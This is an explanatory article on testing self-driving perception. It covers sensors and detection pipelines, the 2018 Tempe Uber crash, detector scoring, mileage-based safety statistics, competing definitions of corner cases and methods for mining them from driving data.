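# Corner cases and adversarial examples as test inputs for self-driving perception

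## How self-driving perception works and why it needs special test inputs

A self-driving vehicle uses software to read its sensors, identify what is on the road and operate the steering and brakes. Perception is the part that turns sensor data into a description of the road, its users and its obstacles. Engineers build it largely from neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than following hand-written rules and work best on scenes that resemble those examples. Vehicles also encounter scenes unlike the examples, such as an overturned lorry or a stop sign half covered in stickers. Nobody can list all such scenes in advance, and most are too rare for ordinary test driving to supply them in useful numbers. Testers therefore search for difficult inputs and sometimes create their own.

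### From sensor to brake

A self-driving car's camera records the scene as a grid of coloured pixels, many times a second. The grid is detailed but doesn't record distances. A 1.2-metre-tall child 20 metres away fills as many rows of pixels as a 1.8-metre-tall adult 30 metres away, so the software has to infer which one is there from context, movement or a second lens. Cameras also perform poorly in low light, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception.

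Lidar supplies the missing distances. It emits pulses of infrared laser light and times their reflections. Light takes a third of a microsecond to travel 50 metres and back, so a pulse that returns after that time has hit something 50 metres away. The distance and the direction of the beam together fix a point in three dimensions, and a full sweep produces a point cloud, the set of all such points around the vehicle. The cloud gives accurate distances but little detail. Beams 0.2 degrees apart land about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so about three in each row hit a person half a metre wide. Lidar also does not register colour, so it cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. Many vehicles also carry radar, which uses radio waves, measures speed directly and keeps working in fog and rain, but has a coarser resolution than either camera or lidar. Sensor fusion combines all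 these data into one description.

An object detector, a model that marks the objects in a scene with boxes, then processes the image or point cloud. It gives each box a class and a confidence score, such as "pedestrian, 0.83". Another network may perform semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel or lidar point a class such as road, car or pedestrian, and so shows where the drivable surface ends. Tracking links each object's boxes across successive frames to estimate its velocity, which a single frame cannot show. Prediction extends the track a few seconds into the future and depends heavily on the class, because pedestrians move differently from lorries. The planning software chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and the control software converts these into steering and brake commands. Every stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. Khan and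 colleagues call this a trust assumption, and it is why a perception error can end in a collision.

Some developers replace this chain with a single end-to-end model. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such models, which take in camera images and output a steering angle and a speed. A tester may have no list of bounding boxes to check and may have to judge the model by its driving alone.

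A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 followed the longer chain almost stage by stage. An Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the street away from any crosswalk. The car's radar had detected her about six seconds before the impact and its lidar soon afterwards, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. At the car's speed, six seconds was roughly 100 metres, so the sensors had worked. For the next five seconds the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, because it could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. While it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane, not across the car's path. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize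 Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software registered a bicycle moving into the car's way only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At 39 mph, the speed at which the car hit her, a car travels 21 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs about 22 metres to stop when braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, names the human operator, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The report lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

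### Scoring a detector

Checking a detector against a known answer requires a measure of how well the predicted box matches the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For example, suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 60 pixels wide and 150 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 15 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 45 × 150 = 6,750 pixels and together cover 9,000 + 9,000 − 6,750 = 11,250 pixels, so the IoU is 6,750 / 11,250 = 0.6. This pedestrian counts as found in a benchmark that requires an IoU of 0.5, but if the benchmark requires 0.7, the same box counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed. Semantic segmentation uses the same ratio, with the pixels of each class in place of the boxes.

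The confidence threshold is the score below which the system discards a box. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose the test images contain ten pedestrians. If the detector reports six boxes at a threshold of 0.8, all of them correct, its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. If it reports twelve boxes at a threshold of 0.3, nine of them correct, its recall rises to 90 per cent and its precision drops to 75 per cent. On the road, a higher threshold makes the car more likely to miss people, and a lower one makes it more likely to brake for nothing. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number for each class by averaging precision over the range of recall as the threshold falls. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of those numbers over all classes, and some benchmarks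 also average over several IoU requirements.

Researchers rank detectors by mAP, which works well enough for that purpose but is poor at revealing rare failures. If a test set has 10,000 pedestrians and a detector misses the only one pushing a bicycle, its recall falls by 0.01 percentage points. Consistently placing boxes 15 pixels off might hardly change the braking, but it can lower the detector's score a great deal under the stricter IoU requirement.

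### What a test needs besides an input

A photograph of a pedestrian at dusk needs an expected answer and a pass criterion before it can serve as a test. For a recording, the expected answer usually comes from annotators, who draw the true boxes by hand. A simulator can export the boxes, since its software placed the objects in the scene. The pass criterion must be specific enough that a detector can clearly fail it, such as "reports a box of class pedestrian, with IoU of at least 0.5 and confidence above 0.6, in every frame from 60 metres inward". "Detects the pedestrian" is too vague.

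The test also needs a stated operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows the engineering standard SAE J3016 and defines this as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed the system, including limits of place, weather and time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. ASAM, an automotive standards organisation, contrasts a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes, among pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system for dry conditions on a divided four-lane road. A cyclist in the lane is routine for the shuttle but should rarely occur for the motorway system.

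Self-driving systems also need testing outside the conditions they were designed for, where the correct response is different. The University of York's safety assurance guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within its defined conditions, and that it detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by itself. Heavy snow is therefore a fair test input even for a system that was never meant to drive in snow, because the system should detect the snow and stop driving. The Tempe crash presents a harder problem. Pedestrians cross city streets away from crosswalks every day, yet WUNC quotes the investigators' finding that Uber's design made no allowance for them, so a tester working from that design alone would have had no reason to include one.

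Tests also differ in how much of the vehicle they involve. A component test gives images or point clouds to the detector and scores the bounding boxes it produces, while a whole-vehicle test evaluates the driving. Car makers have long used both for simpler parts. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives the example of curtain air bags. Engineers measure inflation time and fill capacity over a range of temperatures, then crash whole cars in a laboratory. According to the report, this works because a typical component is simple and its operating conditions are easy to define and recreate, neither of which is true of a vehicle in traffic.

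Tests also differ in whether the system's own actions can change its inputs. In an open-loop test, the tester plays back a fixed recording, so the next frame arrives as recorded even if the software has just commanded full braking. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the car slows down and the next frame shows the pedestrian from further away than if it had not braked. Fortune (2019) reported that after the Tempe crash, Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Replaying the sensor recording could check the identification and the time of the first brake command. Checking that the car would have missed her requires a closed-loop test, because someone has to compute where the car would have gone once it slowed.

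### How many miles without a failure

Developers who do not seek out difficult inputs have to drive and wait for them to occur. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph cover about 22 million miles in a year. If a difficult situation arises once in 10 million miles, the fleet encounters it about twice a year, and in roughly one year out of nine does not encounter it at all.

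Proving that failures are rare takes longer still. Let r be the probability of a failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent of one another, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below r, a developer needs so many failure-free miles that a vehicle with a rate of r would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing them:

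(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small r the natural logarithm of 1 − r is about −r, so the required distance is about 3/r miles. For a rate of one failure per 100 million miles, that is 300 million miles without a failure.

The RAND report is a widely cited application of this argument to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock took the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated that matching it would require 275 million failure-free miles, or 12.5 years of driving by a fleet of a hundred cars. If one death occurs, by the same binomial reasoning, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. They calculated that showing a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles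 and about 500 years. Tests based on more common events require far less driving. Matching the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million failure-free miles, and matching that of reported crashes takes 1.6 million.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) sets out the assumptions behind the calculation. Every mile must carry the same probability of failure, whatever happened in earlier miles, and neither the vehicle nor its operating conditions may change during the test. In practice, developers update their software and move into new cities while testing, and applying the formula strictly would mean restarting the count each time. A confidence level of 95 per cent means that a vehicle worse than the bound would seldom have produced such a clean record, not that the vehicle has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

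Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when the RAND report came out. Their successor, Waymo, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, within two per cent of RAND's 275 million. But Waymo's record does not meet the condition that those miles be free of deaths. A Tucson news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell and was then hit by another car. A rate that counts all deaths has to include this one, whoever was at fault. The French technology site Clubic observed in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the company still has too few miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics.

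Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their injury crash rate with that of human drivers, much as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark. The comparison is the company's own, but Clubic also cites researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American insurers' research body, who found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile in a smaller sample of 50 million miles.

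Testers can drive fewer miles if they also count other evidence. Zhao and colleagues begin with a limited claim that an assessor can defend before any road test, for example 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Many probability distributions fit such a claim, and their method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion given the road results. Strong prior evidence, which they say can come from sources such as design verification and simulation, can then save a great deal of driving, although some targets stay out of reach. Even with better statistics, a crash rate does not identify the scenes that perception gets wrong. Finding those scenes takes inputs chosen for their difficulty, and testers use two kinds. A corner case is a rare or unfamiliar situation that perception may handle wrongly, though researchers disagree about the exact definition.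 An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a model err.

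## What counts as a corner case

*A-Eye* (2022), a paper on collecting corner cases in a driving simulator, explains that in engineering generally, a corner case is a special situation outside a system's normal operating parameters. Traffic has no agreed normal parameters, so researchers on self-driving cars have had to decide for themselves what the term covers. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) called corner case detection an ill-defined problem because no definition was generally accepted. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) found in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that the definition still varied from paper to paper. The choice of definition determines which scenes go into a test set and therefore which failures the test can find.

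### Neighbouring terms

*A-Eye* treats "corner case" and "edge case" as synonyms, but some safety engineers separate them. Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues (2022), in *Space, Time, and Interaction*, report a distinction that Koopman and colleagues made in 2019. Both are rare, but an edge case, such as a sensor value outside its set limits, needs specific attention at the design stage, while a corner case arises when several ordinary conditions coincide. For example, low sun and a wet road are each ordinary, but together they can dazzle a camera from above and below. People who test self-driving software often have such combinations in mind. One respondent to a survey in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) wanted more cases like a car driving fast through heavy fog at night when a black animal crosses the road.

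Bolte and colleagues use "anomaly" for something that departs from normal behaviour and "novelty" for something that departs from the data a model has already seen. When a system trained only in cities joins a motorway for the first time, the manoeuvre is a novelty but hardly an anomaly, since drivers do it every day. The two categories would coincide only if the training data covered everything normal. Rösch and colleagues instead reserve "novelty" for a cluster of anomalies, and add "outlier" for a measurement so far off that a different process seems to have produced it.

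An out-of-distribution input is one that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data. The input doesn't have to be relevant to traffic, so a photograph of a kitchen is out of distribution for a driving model even though it would not be useful in a road test.

### Unpredictable, relevant and in the way

Earlier work on unusual events in video mostly used fixed security cameras, where the background stays still and anything unexpected is worth checking. In video from a moving car, the whole picture changes constantly, and much of what is unexpected doesn't affect the driving. Bolte and colleagues therefore proposed that a corner case exists when there is a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict.

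Each condition excludes some events. A strange event does not count if the system can predict it, because the system can then presumably react to it. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the image is unpredictable, but it does not count because aircraft are usually irrelevant to driving. Pedestrians are a relevant class, but one who behaves erratically far from the car and its future path does not count because of the location.

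The definition depends on someone deciding what is relevant. Bolte and colleagues chose eight mobile classes for their own detector, including people, cars and bicycles, from the 19 that their segmentation network could assign. Vegetation was not one of the eight, so a tree lying across the lane would not qualify, although the definition's wording could easily cover it. They also pointed out that such a network assigns one of its known classes even to an unknown object, so it might label a deer as a person or as part of the terrain. Because the definition requires an object, it does not cover a scratched lens or a snow-covered street.

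### Levels and layers

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), from the same university, filled some of these gaps with a catalogue, *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*. They kept the 2019 definition and added examples to the five levels they had introduced a year earlier. The levels run from single pixels up to whole sequences, ordered by how complex detection is in theory.

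At the pixel level, the image itself is faulty. Dead pixels in the camera affect a few places, while sun at the end of a tunnel can overexpose much of the frame. At the domain level, the setting changes but the objects stay familiar, for example when a car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel in England, where traffic drives on the left. At the object level, something unfamiliar appears, such as a bear in a residential street. At the scene level, familiar objects appear in an unusual place, such as a tree brought down by a storm in the city, or in unusual numbers, such as the crowd at a demonstration.

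Scenario-level corner cases require a series of images, and the catalogue classifies them by danger and unfamiliarity. A "risky" scenario is dangerous but known from the training data, such as overtaking a cyclist. A "novel" scenario is new to the system but not particularly dangerous, such as a first encounter with a railway crossing whose gates are open. An "anomalous" scenario is both dangerous and unknown, such as a person stepping onto the road from behind a parked construction trailer that had completely hidden them.

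A test team can use these examples almost directly as instructions for what to record, which was their purpose. But the catalogue no longer fits the definition it started from, since the railway crossing example doesn't require an unpredictable road user. The table of examples also lists a rush-hour traffic jam, as familiar objects in unusual numbers, although queuing cars are highly predictable. Schmidt and colleagues object that existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams, so a jam is normal input for them. Level 3 systems drive by themselves under set conditions and hand control back to the driver when those conditions end.

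The catalogue also covered only cameras. Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) extended it to other sensors, including lidar and radar, in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*. This matters because a situation that is difficult for one sensor can be easy for another. Dust in the air, for example, can fill a lidar point cloud with false returns but barely affect radar. Heidecker and colleagues grouped the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers, and added a method layer for failures that come from the model. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the method layer as the point where a model reaches its limits, for instance because it lacks knowledge after training on incomplete data. A scene can therefore be a corner case even if a person sees nothing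 odd in it.

Bogdoll and colleagues used the scheme to classify three scenes, assigning sun glare to the sensor layer, a pedestrian in costume to the object level, and a pedestrian briefly hidden by a turning vehicle to the risky scenarios. The earlier catalogue listed the person behind the trailer as an anomalous scenario. It distinguishes risky from anomalous scenarios by whether the training data contained something similar, so the same footage can change category when a developer adds recordings. The levels have lasted nevertheless, and *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving decisions in rare situations, still describes corner cases as ranging from sensor and appearance changes through unusual objects to dangerous interactions.

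### Trajectories and model errors

A car that runs a red light can look exactly like one that drives through on green. It is unusual because of the path it takes in relation to the signal. Rösch and colleagues therefore moved the definition from images to trajectories, meaning a road user's positions and orientations over time. They define a corner case in a trajectory dataset as "a highly relevant but mostly very rare and anomalous trajectory". Its relevance depends on other road users, the surroundings, the traffic rules and, above all, the task.

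Their example is a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. Her path is a corner case for training a model to predict how pedestrians move, wherever the nearest car is, but it is a corner case for safe driving only when a car is close enough for the two to interact.

Rösch and colleagues sorted corner cases into 31 categories by two criteria: the part of the driver or system where the problem originates, and the data needed to recognise it. For example, a driver who knowingly drives through a puddle that covers a large hole makes an error of decision, while a car that leaves the road through aquaplaning has an environmental problem. Causes often overlap. When low winter sun blinds a driver who then takes another car's right of way, the sun, the driver's perception and the driver's willingness to approach at speed all contribute. Rösch and colleagues therefore recommend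 assigning several categories to one situation.

Another line of work starts from the model's errors. Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Corner case data description and detection*, define corner cases for a classifier, which can be written as

{ x : f(x + δ) ≠ label(x) }, for some δ with 0 < |δ| ≤ ε.

Here x is the input, f(x + δ) is the class that the model gives after a small disturbance δ, label(x) is the correct class, and ε limits the size of the disturbance. The set contains inputs that the model gets wrong and inputs that it gets right only narrowly, because they lie close to the boundary between two classes. Since the formula includes neither rarity nor danger, it does cover ordinary scenes that a model misreads, but it treats confusing a bus with a lorry on the far carriageway the same as mistaking a child for a bollard. It also comes close to describing an adversarial example.

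One remedy is to weight errors by relevance. The developer multiplies the expected loss (how wrong the model's output is likely to be) by a weight for how much the error matters, and counts the input as a corner case if the product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a distant bus with an expected loss of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 scores 0.09, so it isn't a corner case. A cyclist a few metres ahead with an expected loss of 0.3 and a weight of 1 scores 0.3 and does count. The result depends heavily on who chooses the weights. Schmidt and colleagues criticise the approach for this ambiguity and for its dependence on a specific model.

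### A definition from the training data

Schmidt and colleagues argue that catalogues of examples make classification subjective, and that definitions based on errors lean too heavily on test metrics. They look at the training data instead. A sensor S turns a real situation s into an observation x = S(s), such as an image, and the observation has a correct label y. Let D be the labelled training data and P_D its probability distribution. A new observation is a corner case if and only if

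P_D(x, y) ≈ 0.

By this definition, a scene is a corner case if the input and its label together have almost no probability under the training data, even if people find the scene ordinary and models handle it correctly.

They then distinguish two cases. In a semantic corner case something new appears in part of an otherwise familiar scene:

P_D(y) ≈ 0 and P_D(x_part) ≈ 0, while P_D(x) > 0.

In a covariate corner case the appearance of the whole input changes, while its contents remain among the labels that the training data covers:

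P_D(x) ≈ 0, while P_D(y) > 0.

The paper's example uses Cityscapes, a set of labelled street images without bad weather or aeroplanes. For a model trained on it, an aeroplane on the road in clear weather is a semantic corner case, and an ordinary street in heavy rain is a covariate one. Judging by the paper's explanation, the first condition means that the general look of the scene stays familiar. It cannot be taken strictly, because an image is never more probable than any part of it, so if the patch showing the aeroplane has almost no probability, neither does the image.

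Most of the older catalogue fits into this scheme. Pixel faults and changes of domain become covariate cases, and unknown objects become semantic ones. The scenario level fits badly, because the information a driver needs may be missing from the current image. For example, a child hidden behind a parked car does not appear in the image, so analysing it better would not reveal her. Schmidt and colleagues call this an observability problem and leave it to a system that uses earlier frames or prior knowledge, such as the rule of driving slowly past parked cars because children may appear.

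Under this definition, a corner case also stops being one when it enters the training data. A developer who trains on fog has no more corner cases in that kind of fog. Rösch and colleagues had noted the same consequence for definitions based on how much a model learns from an example. Developers can therefore deal with corner cases by adding suitable recordings to the training data or altering existing ones. But a model may not learn from the data it is trained on. If a new software version trained on fog still misses pedestrians in fog, the foggy test images no longer count as corner cases, though they are as useful for testing as before. The symbol "≈" also doesn't specify how many pictures of an overturned lorry the training data must contain before overturned lorries count as known.

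### Six situations compared

The table applies these definitions to six situations. The authors gave a few of the verdicts themselves, such as those for the traffic jam in the catalogue and the unseen child in the data-based definition. The others follow from the published wording.

| Situation | Bolte and colleagues | Levels and layers (Breitenstein and colleagues, Heidecker and colleagues) | Rösch and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Schmidt and colleagues |
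|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-hour traffic jam | No, because it is predictable | Yes, scene level | No, unless someone moves unusually | Only if the model errs or nearly errs | Only if the training data lacks jams |
| Child stepping out from behind a parked car | Yes | Yes, scenario level | Yes, if a car is close | Only if the model errs or nearly errs once she is visible | Partly outside the definition while she is hidden |
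| Unknown object in fog | Only if its class counts as relevant and it appears unpredictably in the car's path | Yes, object and domain levels together | Only through its effect on someone's path | Yes, if the model has no class for it | Yes, semantic and covariate together |
| Tree lying across the road | No, under the 2019 list of classes | Yes, scene level | Yes, if a car hits it or swerves | Only if the model errs or nearly errs | Depends on whether the model uses location |
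| Flooded road | No, under the 2019 list of classes | Yes, but the level is debatable | Yes, through a decision or the environment | Depends on the label given to the water | Only if the training data lacks flooded roads |
| Ordinary crossing where the model misses a pedestrian | No, if she walks predictably | Only in the method layer | Only if the error produces an unusual manoeuvre | Yes | No |

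Many people asked for a corner case would first name a child who comes into view late, but she is not a corner case for every part of a self-driving system. Once she is in full view, she may be easy to detect. Her late appearance makes her a harder test for the planning software than for image recognition.

Whether the flooded road counts as a corner case depends largely on how annotators label the water. If they label its surface "road", a segmentation model that marks it as drivable is correct, so the scene is not a corner case under an error-based definition. If they give water its own class, the same output is an error. The label also matters under the data-based definition. A first encounter with a separate water class is a semantic corner case, but water labeled "road" can at most change the appearance of the input.

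The object in fog belongs to two categories, but that does not necessarily make it twice as hard. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a set of images with small obstacles on the road, and tested two segmentation networks on it. The fog made one network worse at detecting the obstacles but had little effect on the other.

### Rare in the world or rare in the data

Bogdoll and colleagues say that corner cases "occur infrequently or represent a critical situation", so a rare situation qualifies, but a common one can too if it is critical. Rösch and colleagues describe corner cases as "mostly very rare". Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify where the situation is rare. Driving on the left is normal in Britain but may be absent from a German dataset. Jaywalking is common in cities, but the design of Uber's test car did not account for it.

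A model learns from its data, so its accuracy should depend on how rare a scenario is in that data, rather than on the road. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a review conducted with the camera manufacturer Axis Communications, suggests a broader definition for software that counts people, one that includes underrepresented scenarios as well as very rare ones. Rarity on the road matters for other decisions, such as estimating how long a test fleet would have to wait for an example or how much a failure would add to the accident rate. But a model can also miss a pedestrian at an ordinary crossing, a scenario that is common on the road and appears in thousands of its training images. A definition that requires rarity excludes this failure, although testers still have to look for it.

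### Harmless corner cases

Some definitions of a corner case require danger. *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (2023) equates corner cases with critical driving events, and *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* defines them as extreme or rare scenarios in which a wrong decision may lead to a severe accident. The catalogue of levels does not require danger, since it includes a harmless railway crossing.

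The argument for requiring a corner case to be dangerous is that test budgets are limited. A system makes many errors that no passenger would notice, and a tester who collects them all may overlook the few fatal ones. *What Does Really Count?* (Breitenstein, Heidecker et al., 2023) addresses this problem by estimating the relevance of corner cases for semantic segmentation, where errors can put pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at imminent risk.

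Conversely, a harmless failure may become dangerous after a small change. A detector that misses a bear beside the road will probably miss the same bear on the road. Danger also depends on the vehicle's speed and on what its planning software does next, neither of which a single image shows. Danger therefore seems more useful for deciding which corner cases to test first than for defining what a corner case is. Rösch and colleagues' shoelace example supports this, since the pedestrian's movement stays the same while its relevance changes with the car's distance.

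### The world, the dataset or the model

A catalogue of situations in the world is useful for testing because someone can write it before any software exists, give the same list to several manufacturers and compare the results. But the listed scenes may not be difficult for the system being tested, as in the traffic jam example.

Model-relative definitions count an input as a corner case when a particular model fails on it. *A-Eye* applied this idea in an experiment where one person steered a simulated car while seeing only the output of a segmentation network, and a second person monitored the situation and intervened when the driving became dangerous. Each intervention marked a corner case. But a test set collected from one model's failures makes that model look terrible and may make another model, which fails on different inputs, look better than it is. Each new version of the model would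 also require a new collection. Even the 2019 definition is partly model-relative, because what "a modern autonomous driving system" cannot predict changes as the systems improve.

Defining corner cases relative to the training dataset looks like a sensible compromise. Two models trained on the same images then share the same corner cases, whatever their design, and a developer can in principle check whether a new scene is a corner case before training anything. A fallen tree is difficult to classify this way, though, because Schmidt and colleagues accept that a familiar object in an unusual place acts like an unknown object for a model that relies on location and is not a corner case for one that ignores it.

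A larger difficulty is estimating the probability of an image from a dataset. A two-megapixel colour photograph consists of six million numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^6,000,000 possible images, a number more than 14 million digits long. Hardly any new photograph will match a training image exactly, so a simple count would give almost every new image a probability of zero and make it a corner case. The definition works only with an estimate that also assigns probability to images similar to those in the training set, which requires choosing a measure of similarity.

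Schmidt and colleagues use a segmentation network to judge how improbable an image is. The network's encoder condenses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, its features, and an image counts as improbable if few training images have similar features. By this measure, images with thin artificial fog were hard to tell from the clear-weather training images. Thin fog also did little harm to the segmentation. One network reached a mean IoU of 75.8 per cent in the thinnest fog and 68.5 per cent in the densest. They take this as support for their definition, since fog that hardly changes the distribution should hardly count as a corner case. That is plausible, although the comparison covers only three densities of fog on one dataset. The measure also depends on features the network learned. With a different network, the same foggy street could be further from the training images and so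 count as a corner case.

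## Finding corner cases in recorded driving data

A fleet of test cars records far more data than people can label. A single vehicle can produce terabytes an hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on searching driving logs, and most of it shows routine events such as cruising on a motorway or waiting at a traffic light. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked rare objects in 423,798 street images, averaging more than a minute per image. At one minute each, a million frames would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten years of work for one person.

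Mining software reduces this work by scoring every frame by how unusual or difficult it seems, so that people label only the highest-scoring frames. The same software could also run in the car and warn the driving system about an unusual scene. Bolte and colleagues proposed their detector for both purposes, which they call offline and online use, but online use needs far greater accuracy.

### Errors in predicting the next video frame

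Bolte and colleagues train a network on ordinary driving video to predict each frame from the ones before it. If a pedestrian suddenly steps out, the real frame differs from the predicted one where she appears. The system subtracts one image from the other to get an error e(i) for each pixel i. A segmentation network then labels the pixels, and the system sets the error to zero wherever the label is not one of the eight mobile classes. It adds up the remaining squared errors, giving more weight to pixels lower in the image:

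ε′ = Σ e(i)² · (1 − h(i) / (H − 1)).

Here H is the number of pixel rows and h(i) is the row of pixel i, counted from the bottom. The weight falls from full at the bottom row to about half midway up and zero at the top. Height in the image is a rough substitute for distance, and Bolte and colleagues suggest that a real system would measure distance with lidar.

Finally, the system rescales the sums so that the lowest in the recording becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The most surprising frame therefore scores 1 even if the whole drive was uneventful. The score ranks the frames within a recording but cannot show whether any of them is a corner case.

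For a first trial, Bolte and colleagues used three demonstration videos from Cityscapes, training on two and testing on the third. Finely textured areas produced large errors, so they blurred both images before subtracting. In the video they present, a woman crossing the road in a bend received the highest score. An oncoming car close to the camera also scored high, although oncoming cars are common. No dataset of labelled corner cases existed in 2019, so they could not calculate how many the system would find or miss.

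In a related method, a generative model rebuilds a single image, and the areas it rebuilds badly probably contain something unfamiliar. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) describes several such systems, including some for obstacles on the road. Unlike Bolte's system, these systems can detect an object that has not moved since the recording began.

### Model uncertainty

A segmentation network gives each pixel a probability for every class it was trained to recognize, and these probabilities add up to 1. If the highest is only 0.3, no class is a clear match, and the pixel may belong to something unfamiliar. Checking the highest probability takes very little extra computation, because the network already calculates the probabilities. But the network can still give one class a high probability when it processes an unknown object. Chan and colleagues note that networks tend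 to be overconfident about such objects.

Some methods therefore change how the network expresses uncertainty. Bayesian methods treat the network's parameters as distributions, which takes so much computation that researchers use approximations. Others train the network on additional images of unrelated objects. Schmidt and colleagues use two existing networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, that estimate how much evidence supports each class. With K classes and a value κ for each, the uncertainty of a pixel is

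u = K / (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_K).

For 19 classes with κ = 1 each, u is 1, which means there is no evidence. If evidence raises the sum of the κ values to 190, u falls to 0.1. Schmidt and colleagues show both networks marking a frisbee and a bear as unknown, but only as illustrations. They refer to earlier papers for measurements.

Choosing frames requires one number per image. The obvious choice, the average uncertainty of the pixels, hides small objects. A tyre on the road that covers a thousandth of the image can raise the average by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the network is completely uncertain about it.

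### Distance and density in a model's features

Schmidt and colleagues judge how improbable an image is by comparing the network's internal features for that image with those for the training images, rather than by measuring how uncertain the network's output is. They average the features over the height and width of each image, then either measure the distance to the 50th-nearest training image or fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training images' features and calculate the density at the new image's features. A large distance or a low density marks the image as unusual.

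They compared both methods with averaged uncertainty, using Cityscapes as the ordinary data and five other datasets as the unusual data. One of their measures, the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall (FPR95), is the share of ordinary images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the unusual ones. Another, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent.

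The Gaussian mixture had an FPR95 of 0.8 per cent on Indian street scenes, 0.6 per cent on the A2D2 driving dataset and 0.3 per cent on ACDC, which contains fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The nearest-neighbour method did about as well. Averaged uncertainty had an FPR95 of 94 per cent or more on all three. Its AUROC was below 50 per cent in seven of ten comparisons, so in those seven the networks were on average more uncertain about the ordinary images than about the unusual ones.

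However, those three datasets come from other recording projects, so the detector may partly be recognising a different camera or city. Adding artificial fog to Cityscapes images avoids this problem because only the fog changes, and the mixture's FPR95 on those images was 64 per cent. In a separate test by fog density, it was 84 per cent in the thinnest fog, 45 per cent in medium fog and 7 per cent in the densest.

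Because this method averages the features over the whole image, it is also unsuitable for finding a single small object. *SAFe* (2026) instead combines feature densities over segments of the image, so its result also shows where the unfamiliar object is.

### Disagreement between sensors or models

If lidar measures a solid object in the road and the camera's detector detects nothing there, one of them is probably wrong. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used such disagreements, without human labels, to search ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes.

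Their software first removes the lidar points that lie on the ground and groups the rest into clusters, each roughly one object. It projects the clusters onto the camera image and draws a box around each. A segmentation network then removes boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings and vegetation. Next, an object detector trained on millions of similar scenes marks the objects it recognizes, and the software deletes every box that closely overlaps one of them. The remaining boxes contain objects that the lidar measured but the detector did not mark. These include ordinary cars and pedestrians that the detector missed, because the software compares the boxes with the detector's output rather than with human labels.

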